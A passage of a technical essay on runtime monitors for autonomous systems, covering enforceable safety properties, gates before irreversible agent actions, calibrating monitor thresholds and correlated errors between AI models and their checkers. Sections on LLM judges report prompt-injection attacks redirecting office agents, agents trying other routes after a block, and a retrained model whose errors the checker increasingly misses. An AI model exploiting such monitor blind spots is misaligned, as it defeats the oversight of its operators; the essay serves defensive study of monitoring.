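2. Part of the pull only cancels gravity. The remaining four times gravity, or about 39 metres per second squared, bends the path into a curve with a radius of 300²/39, or about 2,300 metres.
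3. Levelling out from 50 degrees along this curve costs 2,300 × (1 − cos 50°), or about 820 metres.

The system therefore has to act at least 1,050 metres above the ground, plus the margin. Each second of delay would use up another 230 metres of height.

Fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The engineers therefore ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then prevent collisions. They used flight tests to find the point by which pilots would have pulled up themselves, and made the system wait until after it. This keeps false interventions rare, but in some situations an earlier pull-up would have left more room.

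In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft rolled into a steep dive at more than 1,000 km/h while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By mid-2019, the official count was seven aircraft and eight pilots saved, and later counts are higher. For each save, reviewers judged that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is harder to accept when the pilot was only distracted than when he was unconscious.

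All four conditions are easier to meet here than on a street. The list contains one scenario, hills do not appear suddenly as a pedestrian can from behind a parked van, and the same manoeuvre works from almost any position in which the aircraft still has enough speed. The system protects the aircraft only where these advantages hold. Its stored terrain map does not show other aircraft or newly built masts, and it does not intervene during a landing, because the pilot intends to reach the ground.

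## Which rules can a monitor enforce at all?

Auto GCAS works because there is a last moment when pulling up can still save a diving aircraft. Some rules have no such moment, so no monitor can enforce them, however good its sensors are. Computer scientists have worked out which rules these are, mostly in research on computer security. Their results also apply to vehicles and medical devices, but vehicles complicate this because they keep moving after their programs stop.

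### Traces

A trace records one run of a system as a sequence of events. One of the shuttle's traces might begin "leave the depot, speed up to 25 km/h, pass a parked van, brake". A rule divides all possible traces, including endless ones, into permitted and forbidden.

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "The shuttle never exceeds the safe speed" is a safety property. "After an alarm, the shuttle eventually reaches a stop" is a liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction precise. If *P* is the set of permitted traces, the definitions are:

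- Safety: if a trace *σ* is not in *P*, it has a finite beginning *β* such that *β* followed by *τ* is not in *P* for any continuation *τ*.
- Liveness: for every finite trace *β*, there is a continuation *τ* such that *β* followed by *τ* is in *P*.

Once the shuttle exceeds the safe speed, it has broken the speed rule, and driving slowly afterwards doesn't change that. But no finite record can prove that the shuttle has broken the rule about eventually stopping after an alarm, because a shuttle that is still moving ten minutes later could stop in the next second.

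The terms "safety" and "liveness" don't indicate how dangerous a violation would be. "Never play music" is a safety property, while "eventually take the injured passenger to hospital" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the shuttle must stop within 60 seconds of an alarm, a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time is up. Many ordinary instructions combine both kinds of property. For example, "Drive to the depot without exceeding the safe speed" includes a safety property about speed and a liveness property about arriving. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about single traces can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

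### What stopping a run can achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the rule must judge each trace on its own, without comparing it with others.
2. The run could end at any moment. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't wait to see whether later steps put things right. A broken trace must therefore stay broken, whatever follows.
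3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every forbidden trace must break the rule at some finite point.

Every forbidden trace therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

"Eventually reach a stop" doesn't meet these requirements, because a shuttle that is still moving has not complied yet but may do so later. A monitor that ended every such run would end all of them immediately, and one that waited would never reach a point at which the shuttle had definitely broken the rule. In Schneider's similar example from online sales, a monitor can prevent a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller might do nothing at all.

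For rules that are safety properties, the monitor only has to remember the relevant part of the past. Schneider describes it as an automaton, a device with a set of states and instructions for moving between them. Two states are enough for the shuttle to obey a traffic officer:

| State | Officer signals stop | Officer waves the shuttle on | Model tries to move off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Change to "held" | Stay in "free" | Allow |
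| Held | Stay in "held" | Change to "free" | Block |

If a passing lorry hides the officer, the state doesn't change and the shuttle stays where it is.

The table works only if the designers define its events correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and a rule against sending has to cover them all. Similarly, the model can start the shuttle moving by accelerating or by releasing the brake on a slope. A monitor that blocked only acceleration would let the shuttle roll into the junction.

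Monitors that only stop runs are easy to combine. If one enforces a speed limit and another enforces the officer's order, a run continues only while both permit it, so together they enforce both rules. A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the designers need, since stopping additional runs never violates a safety property. However, stricter rules cause more false blocks, and the strictest possible rule would prevent the shuttle from ever leaving the depot.

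### Delaying and inserting actions

Real monitors can often do more than end a run. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. In the paper, a monitor must be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule (no misses), and transparent, meaning it preserves every run that already obeys the rule (no false blocks).

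An edit automaton can meet both requirements for some liveness properties by reporting an action as done before carrying it out. For example, if a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, the monitor holds each payment back but reports to the program that it has gone through. When the confirmation arrives, the monitor releases both. If it never arrives, no money moves. Databases use the same technique to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

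Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property that a computer can check and that permits a system to do nothing. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an endless trace obeys it if and only if infinitely many of the trace's finite prefixes do. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties, but it leaves out some sensible rules.

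Suppose the shuttle has two doors, and every door it opens must eventually close. It opens the front door and then the rear one, then closes and reopens each in turn, forever. Each door always closes again, so the endless trace obeys the rule. But after the first opening, the doors are never both closed. An edit automaton that holds back the commands until both are closed would therefore hold them back forever. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern with computer resources that a program opens and closes.

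The technique also requires that the monitor can delay an action without consequences. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then examine the reply, because nobody will reply to an unsent email. Actions whose effect depends on timing are just as difficult. If a monitor delays a braking command by one second when the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second, the shuttle starts to brake 8 metres further on. Once a pump has injected a drug, no monitor can suppress the dose. Edit automata lose the advantage of pretending for actions like these.

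Monitors can insert actions, as a braking fallback does, but monitors that do so may interfere with each other. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two monitors for Android phones that act when a user leaves an app. One makes the app release the phone's media player, and the other makes it stop playback. Each works on its own, but if the release comes first, the command to stop reaches a player that the app no longer controls, and the app fails with an error. Riganelli and colleagues checked 25 monitors for conflicts before running them together and found some that were incompatible. Waymo's school bus fault was a similar conflict between two rules.

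### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by stopping a run. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as the time runs out. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

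*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to cover this problem. It distinguishes controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events the monitor can only observe, and compares two rules about time. A monitor can enforce "after a failure, nobody may log in for three time units" because it can observe the failure and the clock and block every login during that time. It cannot enforce "a delivery must follow every request within three time units" by stopping the system, because a tick of the clock breaks this rule and the monitor cannot prevent the tick.

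They proved that a monitor of this type can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold:

1. Every violation comes about through an event that the monitor could have prevented.
2. A computer can determine whether a finite trace still has a permitted continuation.
3. The rule permits the empty trace, so the system is not in violation before it starts.

Schneider showed only that an enforceable rule must be a safety property. Basin and colleagues give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so a monitor can enforce any rule that meets them.

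The shuttle's monitor can withhold acceleration and apply the brakes, but it cannot stop the shuttle instantly. It can observe the clock and the pedestrians but not control them. Suppose the shuttle passes a parked van at 29 km/h, a speed from which it needs 12 metres to stop, and a person steps out 6 metres ahead. Until the person stepped out, the trip could still have continued without harm, and the monitor could not prevent that step. "Never hit a pedestrian" is therefore a safety property that the monitor cannot enforce in this form.

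The policy therefore has to forbid an earlier state, in which harm depends only on an event that the monitor can't prevent. If a person could appear 6 metres ahead, the shuttle may not travel faster than about 19 km/h. But it can't slow from 29 to 19 km/h instantly either. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 8.7 metres to slow down, so the monitor has to intervene at least that far before the point where the cap applies. Engineers keep working backwards until the monitor can prevent every violation by refusing or replacing a command. The states still allowed are the recoverable states of the Simplex architecture, and a shield finds them by automatic search.

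How much this restricts the shuttle depends on the event. Suppose the shuttle must stop within 60 seconds of an alarm. It needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 29 km/h, so the monitor can leave the model in control for 57.5 seconds before applying the brakes. A shuttle still travelling at 29 km/h would miss the deadline if it braked any later, so the intervention doesn't change any run that would have met the deadline.

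The pedestrian rule causes much more delay, because most parked vans hide nobody and the cap slows the shuttle on many trips that would have ended well without it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that researchers also classify monitors by how freely they may alter runs that already comply. A monitor for road traffic needs considerable freedom to alter such runs, and its designers have to accept the resulting delays.

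Working backwards from some harms produces a policy that permits almost nothing. To guarantee that no lorry ever hits the shuttle from behind, the policy would have to keep the shuttle off every road that lorries use.

### Gates before irreversible actions

Software agents that send emails or transfer money also take irreversible actions. The preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) analyses gates that allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect. Its first theorem is that a sound and transparent gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise the permitted histories. The rule must permit at least one trace, and the gate must receive correct answers to factual questions, such as whether an email contains personal data.

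One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate keeps track of the actions that have taken effect and blocks any action that would leave no way to obey the rule. A blocked action has no effect, so the history remains acceptable.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace is forbidden, even though every finite beginning of it can be continued into a permitted trace. At each step, the gate has only the beginning to work from, so it cannot distinguish the forbidden trace from a permitted one. It has to allow the next action, since blocking it might interrupt a permitted trace. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden trace.

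Ray applies this to the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment back, but a gate has to decide immediately. Blocking the payment may interrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come, while the confirmation may never come if the gate lets the payment through. Letting the gate replace actions or decide at random doesn't make such rules enforceable.

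Designers can often avoid the problem by reversing the order of events. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. For a drug pump, designers could replace "a nurse eventually checks every dose" with "no dose until a nurse has checked it". The new rule is stricter and may delay an urgent dose.

Ray acknowledges that the theorem builds on Schneider's. It adds an exact description of the memory a gate needs and covers actions that carry unlimited data, such as recipients and amounts. However, Ray assumes that blocking an action is always safe. That is reasonable for a rule about what the agent may email, but if a gate blocks the shuttle's steering command at 29 km/h, the shuttle may continue straight into a wall. For a moving machine, designers first have to restrict the policy to recoverable states, and the gate has to replace a blocked command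 with one from the fallback.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

Designers may not notice that a rule can never fire and therefore offers no protection. Suppose a typing error makes the shuttle's monitor brake only when the speed is both above 19 km/h and below 9 km/h. A reader would spot this contradiction, but could miss a similar one among hundreds of interacting rules. Designers would therefore benefit from a program that could determine, for any rule set, whether it can ever block anything.

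Ray proves that no such checker can exist if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. With these counters, someone can write a rule set that simulates any computer program and blocks an action only if that program finishes. If a checker worked for every rule set, we could use it to determine whether any given program finishes, which no general method can do. A monitor can still enforce these rules, because it only has to follow them one step at a time.

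The check becomes possible in a more restricted language. Its main restrictions are that counters can only go up and that rules can compare them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. Once a counter passes the largest number in any rule, its exact value no longer matters. For a limit of 100 payments a day, the checker needs to distinguish only 102 cases: the counts from 0 to 100, and "more than 100". If the same limit applies separately to each recipient, checking one recipient is enough. The language can express spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

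This limit probably matters less for vehicles than for software agents. The shuttle may need to count passengers getting on and off, but if it has room for 12, the count can take only 13 values. Basin and colleagues found a similar limit on deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given rule at all. A computer can always decide this if a finite automaton can represent the rule, although the computation may become very large. For a richer class of rules, which includes "after a failure, undo all steps in reverse order", no method works in every case.

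A successful check shows that a rule can fire, but not that it fires in the right situations, such as when a person is in front of the shuttle.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements, called hyperproperties, don't apply to any single trace. Schneider's example is information leakage. Suppose the shuttle publishes its position, and its operator promises that this won't reveal whether anyone is on board. One evening, the shuttle skips a stop. The record of that trip doesn't show whether this reveals that the shuttle is empty, because that depends on whether it would also have skipped the stop with passengers on board.

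A monitor that sees only one run cannot check this requirement. It can enforce a stricter safety property that rules out this leak, such as "never skip a stop", but the shuttle will then make many needless stops.

Ligatti and colleagues mention another requirement of this type, that encryption keys be evenly distributed over all of a program's runs. No individual key can violate it. Similarly, a single trip, with or without a crash, can't prove whether a vehicle meets a limit on fatal collisions per hour of driving. A monitor can block commands that would raise the rate, but engineers need evidence from many runs to find out whether the rate is acceptable.

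## What can be promised when the monitor makes mistakes?

The proofs about enforceable rules assume that a monitor can always tell whether an action would break the rule. A real monitor often has to estimate this from a camera image or text, and some of its estimates are wrong, so its designers can't promise that it will stop every unsafe action. They may still be able to promise that it will miss no more than a stated share of unsafe actions, but such a promise requires many examples of them and holds only while conditions in use match those examples.

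### Misses and false blocks

A miss lets an unsafe action through, and a false block stops a safe one. Suppose one of the shuttle's monitors checks for people partly hidden behind a parked van and sorts each laser scan by echo strength. The figures below are invented.

| Echo | Share of scans with a person | Share of scans without a person | Misses if the monitor brakes at this strength or above | False blocks |
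|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Faint | 9% | 15% | 1% | 20% |
| None | 1% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because safe and unsafe cases can look alike, as the almost white camera images did. One percent of the scans with a person return no echo, as do most scans without a person, so the monitor can catch that one percent only by stopping the shuttle every time.

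Ray uses a classical result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to find the best compromise between misses and false blocks. The designers rank the readings by how much more common they are in unsafe cases than in safe ones, then block from the top down until the miss rate is low enough. In the table, the ratios are 70, 5, 0.6 and about 0.01. To reach a miss rate between two rows, the monitor can brake for a random fraction of the scans with the next reading. Braking for half of the faint echoes gives 5.5 percent misses and 12.5 percent false blocks. No other rule that uses the same readings can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate, even if it combines several judges.

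Better information can improve the compromise. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions by a software agent. In each pair, the user had requested one action and an untrusted source had requested the other. Judges were scored on whether they rated the unauthorised action as riskier. A judge that sees only the action can't do better than guessing, which scores 50 percent. When the judges also saw the source, a language model with 7 billion parameters scored 97 percent. A model with 3 billion parameters scored only 56 percent, and one with half a billion stayed at 50, so the extra information helps only if the monitor can use it. On the shuttle, a thermal camera might reduce errors more than any change to the laser threshold.

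### How small miss rates add up

Even a monitor with a low miss rate will probably miss something if it has to act often enough. If it misses each dangerous proposal with probability *β*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in *n* dangerous proposals is

1 − (1 − *β*)ⁿ

If a monitor misses each dangerous proposal independently with probability 0.001, the probability that it misses at least one of 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This probability is about 10 percent for 100 proposals and over 99 percent for 5,000.

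If each shuttle's driving model makes 40 potentially fatal mistakes a year, a fleet of 25 makes 1,000. Even if the monitor caught 99.9 percent of them, it would more likely than not miss at least one in the first year.

The formula doesn't apply if the misses have a common cause. In an extreme case, dirt on a sensor might have a 0.1 percent chance of making the monitor miss all 1,000 dangerous proposals. The chance of any miss would then be 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, but the expected number of misses would still be one.

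Even if designers don't know how the misses depend on each other, the chance of at least one miss is never more than *n* × *β*. To keep this bound to 5 percent over 1,000 dangerous proposals, designers need a monitor that misses no more than one in 20,000.

### Conformal calibration

Designers rarely know the exact distribution of a monitor's scores, but conformal calibration lets them set a threshold without it. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined this method with a simulator to limit the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert. They applied it to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects.

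For a monitor that gives riskier actions higher scores, the procedure is as follows.

1. The designers hold out *n* unsafe examples that they did not use to build the monitor.
2. The monitor scores each example.
3. The designers choose the highest miss rate they will accept, *ε*, and calculate (*n* + 1) × *ε*, rounded down to a whole number *k*.
4. They set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. In service, the monitor blocks every action that scores at least this much.

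With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, *k* is 5, so the fifth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If the next unsafe action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the action only if its score is in one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5 percent.

If *k* is zero, no score can serve as the threshold, so the monitor has to block everything, which trivially meets any target for misses. This happens whenever there are too few unsafe examples. A target of 5 percent requires at least 19, and a target of one in 20,000 requires at least 19,999.

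Ray describes a way to use fewer examples when a system makes many decisions. The designers treat a whole episode, such as a day of driving, as one example and use the lowest score of any unsafe action in it. Nineteen episodes are then enough to set a 5 percent limit on episodes with a miss, however many decisions each contains. This requires whole episodes in service to resemble the recorded ones.

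### What the bound leaves open

The 5 percent is an average over both the calibration examples and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A particular set of examples can produce a threshold that misses more than 5 percent. With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. If all 19 score above the lowest-scoring tenth of unsafe actions, the monitor will miss more than 10 percent of them in service. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent, and the designers can't tell from the 19 scores whether it has happened.

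The average can also hide a group that the monitor handles badly. If a tenth of the pedestrians are children, a monitor could miss 1 percent of the adults and 41 percent of the children and still miss only 5 percent overall. Designers can calibrate separately for children, but then they need enough examples of children.

The bound also requires the cases seen in service to resemble the calibration examples. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new case could equally well have been one of the calibration examples. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may fail in practice. A new season or an updated driving model can break it, and either can also make the Good-Turing estimate inaccurate. A bound calibrated on ordinary data also does not cover an adversary who tries to deceive the monitor.

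*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from misses to other losses, but the loss must never increase as the monitor becomes stricter. Otherwise, the actual risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. Misses meet this requirement because a stricter monitor never misses more. The total number of injuries may not meet it, because a stricter monitor also brakes more often on clear roads, where a bus may hit the shuttle from behind. Injuries could therefore fall at first and then rise as the monitor becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives guarantees for such losses.

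### Language models as judges of agents

Ray calibrated 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks. Of these, 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were instructions an attacker wanted the agent to follow. The judges rated the risk of each instruction from its text alone. Given one instruction of each kind, they rated the attacker's as riskier in 66 to 86 percent of cases, and larger models weren't consistently better.

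When the target was to miss at most 5 percent of violations, all 23 judges blocked everything, because each calibration used half of the 35 violations, fewer than the 19 the method needs. At a target of 10 percent, a judge with 9 billion parameters missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of ordinary requests. At 20 percent, it missed about 14 percent, but the uncertainty range extended to 26 percent, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

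Everything is blocked at the 5 percent target mainly because the sample is small. In another test with 60 hand-labelled actions and a target of 10 percent, false blocks averaged 58 percent for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 3 percent for one with 7 billion. A more accurate judge can therefore meet the same target with far fewer false blocks.

Ray then placed judges in front of a working agent, this time with fixed thresholds. The agent handled banking, workplace messages, travel bookings and general office work while an attacker tried to redirect it. An episode is one attempt at a task.

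| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25% |
| Light gate (7 billion parameters) | 12% | 30 | 24% |
| Strict gate (3 billion parameters) | 78% | 4 | 18% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but partly because it blocked nearly four out of five calls. If each attack had depended on a single call, a gate that blocked calls at random at the same rate in each type of task would have let about 14 of the 45 attacks through. The judge let only 4 through. The light gate's improvement could be due to chance.

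Much of the blocking was unnecessary. In general office work, which made up 560 of the episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85 percent of the calls in these episodes, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26 to 16 percent.

These were office tasks, not life-critical ones, and both the agent and the judges were small models. So the attack rates don't indicate how often a monitor on a shuttle would miss a pedestrian.

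### Blocking changes what the system does next

The agent's next proposal depends on whether the gate blocked the last one. Ray reran 389 episodes with and without the strict gate to look for this effect. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray's explanation for the 5 is that blocking an action can lead the agent to try something else, which lets another attack succeed. Some of the 5 may have been chance, because repeated runs differed slightly even under the same conditions. For the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it may have caused almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

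A test on recordings would not have revealed these new attacks. Suppose engineers record the shuttle's drives without a monitor and later check which dangerous commands the monitor would have blocked. The monitor might catch every attempt to pass a parked van too fast. But on the road, the driving model might respond to the block by steering into the opposite lane, which it never did in the recordings.

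Ray proves that this problem has no general statistical solution. Two driving models could behave identically until they are blocked, after which one waits and the other tries something else dangerous. Recordings made without the monitor would be the same for both, so no analysis of them can determine which model the shuttle has. Engineers have to run the system with the monitor switched on, in simulation or on a closed track, and observe how it responds to being blocked.

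A monitor can also block fewer harmless proposals, at the same level of risk, if it uses the scores of proposals it has already blocked. In a calculated example by Ray, a system makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same low risk score, but it is far more dangerous if the first one scored high. With the risk of an unsafe episode limited to 5 percent, the best gate that uses the first score blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per episode on average. One that uses only the current score and the time blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

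Developers introduce another kind of feedback when they retrain an AI on the answers its monitor rejects. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tried this with a language model that solves school maths problems and a second model that checks its solutions. The retraining made the first model worse. Throughout the training run, about 3 percent of the delivered answers were wrong according to the checker, while the true share ranged from 14 to 32 percent. The experiment was a single run, so the exact course may differ in others, but the gap is large. An operator who counts only the monitor's alarms can't see the errors it misses, so the operator needs a separate record of what happened.

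### When the AI and its monitor fail together

An AI monitor can make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, even if they run on separate computers and use separate cameras. If both were trained on similar images, they may have a common-mode failure, such as both overlooking a person in an unusual costume.

Suppose the shuttle encounters 10,000 pedestrians. The driving model and the monitor each miss 100 of them, or 1 percent. The table shows how many each detects if their errors are independent and if they are strongly correlated.

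| | Independent: monitor detects | Independent: monitor misses | Correlated: monitor detects | Correlated: monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model detects | 9,801 | 99 | 9,860 | 40 |
| Model misses | 99 | 1 | 40 | 60 |

One pedestrian goes unnoticed by both systems if their errors are independent, and 60 do if the errors are correlated. In either case, testing the systems separately would show a miss rate of 1 percent for each. From those rates alone, engineers can conclude only that between 0 and 100 pedestrians go unnoticed by both systems. They need to know how often the monitor detects pedestrians that the model has missed, which is 99 percent of the time in the independent case and 40 percent in the correlated one.

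A model is unlikely to check its own work independently. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images and then had them judge proposed answers. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, even though it was not told where the answer came from. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model made the same or a compatible error in 79 percent of cases.

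Using a different model helps, but different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

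More recent tests show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A monitor could block whenever any of the 15 models flags a problem, but it would then also make every false block that any of them would make.

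Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some wrong answers attract almost any model, so raw agreement partly reflects the choice of answers. This helps explain the errors, but a pedestrian whom every model finds hard to see is in the same danger whatever the cause. These studies tested language models on questions, not vehicles on roads, so they can't provide a figure for the shuttle. They suggest that its designers should measure how much the models' errors overlap instead of assuming the errors are independent.

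Checks by a different model are still worthwhile. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) studied 37 models and found that a checker from another model family improved results more than a checker from the same family or a model checking its own work. The benefit shrank as the two models became more similar, and it was largest for maths and logic. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because a strong checker can make few errors overall even if the model it checks makes many of the same ones.

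Improving the AI can make the monitor's task harder. Rajput and colleagues kept the same checker and increased the size of the model it checked. The checker missed 12 percent of the smallest model's errors but 55 percent of a much larger model's, because the larger model's remaining errors were more convincing. If a driving model made a tenth as many dangerous mistakes but the monitor's miss rate rose by this much, the number of undetected mistakes would fall only by about half. A stronger checker missed about 5 percent of errors on harder problems, but it also rejected roughly 15 percent of the correct answers.

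Adding similar monitors has limited value. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks in which some errors are more likely than others to pass every check. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of errors. Three independent monitors would together miss 0.1 percent. But if half of each monitor's misses are errors that no monitor of this type can detect, three monitors would together miss about 5 percent, and adding more would not bring the rate below 5 percent.

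A monitor can avoid some of the errors it would share with the model if it does a different task. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examine that detail without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that solved the problem again independently.

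Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. They propose that simpler or different systems guard these guards, with conventionally engineered systems as the last layer. On the shuttle, a learned monitor could look for people, and a simple rule could brake for any solid object the laser scanner detects in the shuttle's path. A carnival costume might confuse both image models, but the scanner would still detect the person wearing it.

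## How much evidence would show that fatal scenarios are absent?

Even with a learned monitor and a laser-triggered brake, the shuttle has some chance of killing someone, and its designers have to show that this chance is small enough. The most direct way is to drive the shuttle for a long time and count the fatal failures. This works well for failures that happen every week, but if a failure must happen less than once in a lifetime of driving, even a long test without one is weak evidence that the shuttle meets that requirement.

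### The rule of three

Suppose fatal failures occur independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of driving *n* hours without one is e^(−*λn*). A test without failures can't reveal the exact value of *λ*, but it can rule out rates so high that such a test would have been very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5 percent:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, the statistical rule of three lets its designers claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3 per 10,000 hours. Any higher rate would have caused a failure in more than 95 percent of such tests.

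To support a claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for 3 billion hours, about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand identical copies running at once would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the total hours of operation, so the test would have to last more than 50% longer.

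The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. That record becomes weaker evidence if human drivers get used to such vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) examined two possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to extrapolate from the growing intervals between failures as engineers fix faults, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

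In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) asked what a failure-free test implies about the future. If an assessor starts with no reason to prefer any particular failure rate, the chance that a system with *n* failure-free hours will survive another *t* hours is

*n* / (*n* + *t*)

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the shuttle would have a 91 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 10,000, and a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 100,000. An assessor who already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons, not the test. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as good development methods and experience with similar products, adds too little to make up for the limits of testing.

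### Miles without a driver

Cars are easier to assess than aircraft because people accept far more deaths on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no worse than this average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

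By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's first figure. But that figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes during those miles. Crash reports to NHTSA describe both. In San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo was stationary when the collision happened. In Tempe in September 2025, the Waymo was slowing down to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when it collided with a motorcycle. The Tucson news article *Data* adds that the motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind, fell into the road and was then hit by another car, which fled.

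With two fatal crashes, the 95 percent upper bound is about 6.3/*n*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national average, although the observed rate is 0.7, so we can't tell from the record whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Leaving out both crashes, because one car was stationary and the other was hit from behind, would lower the bound to 1.1, about the national average. But that average includes deaths in crashes that somebody else caused, so the comparison would favour Waymo.

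The national average is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo advises against using it and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. At roughly 200 million miles a year, close to its recent pace, Waymo would need over 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles. Deaths also occur outside the period and cities that Waymo's figures cover. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

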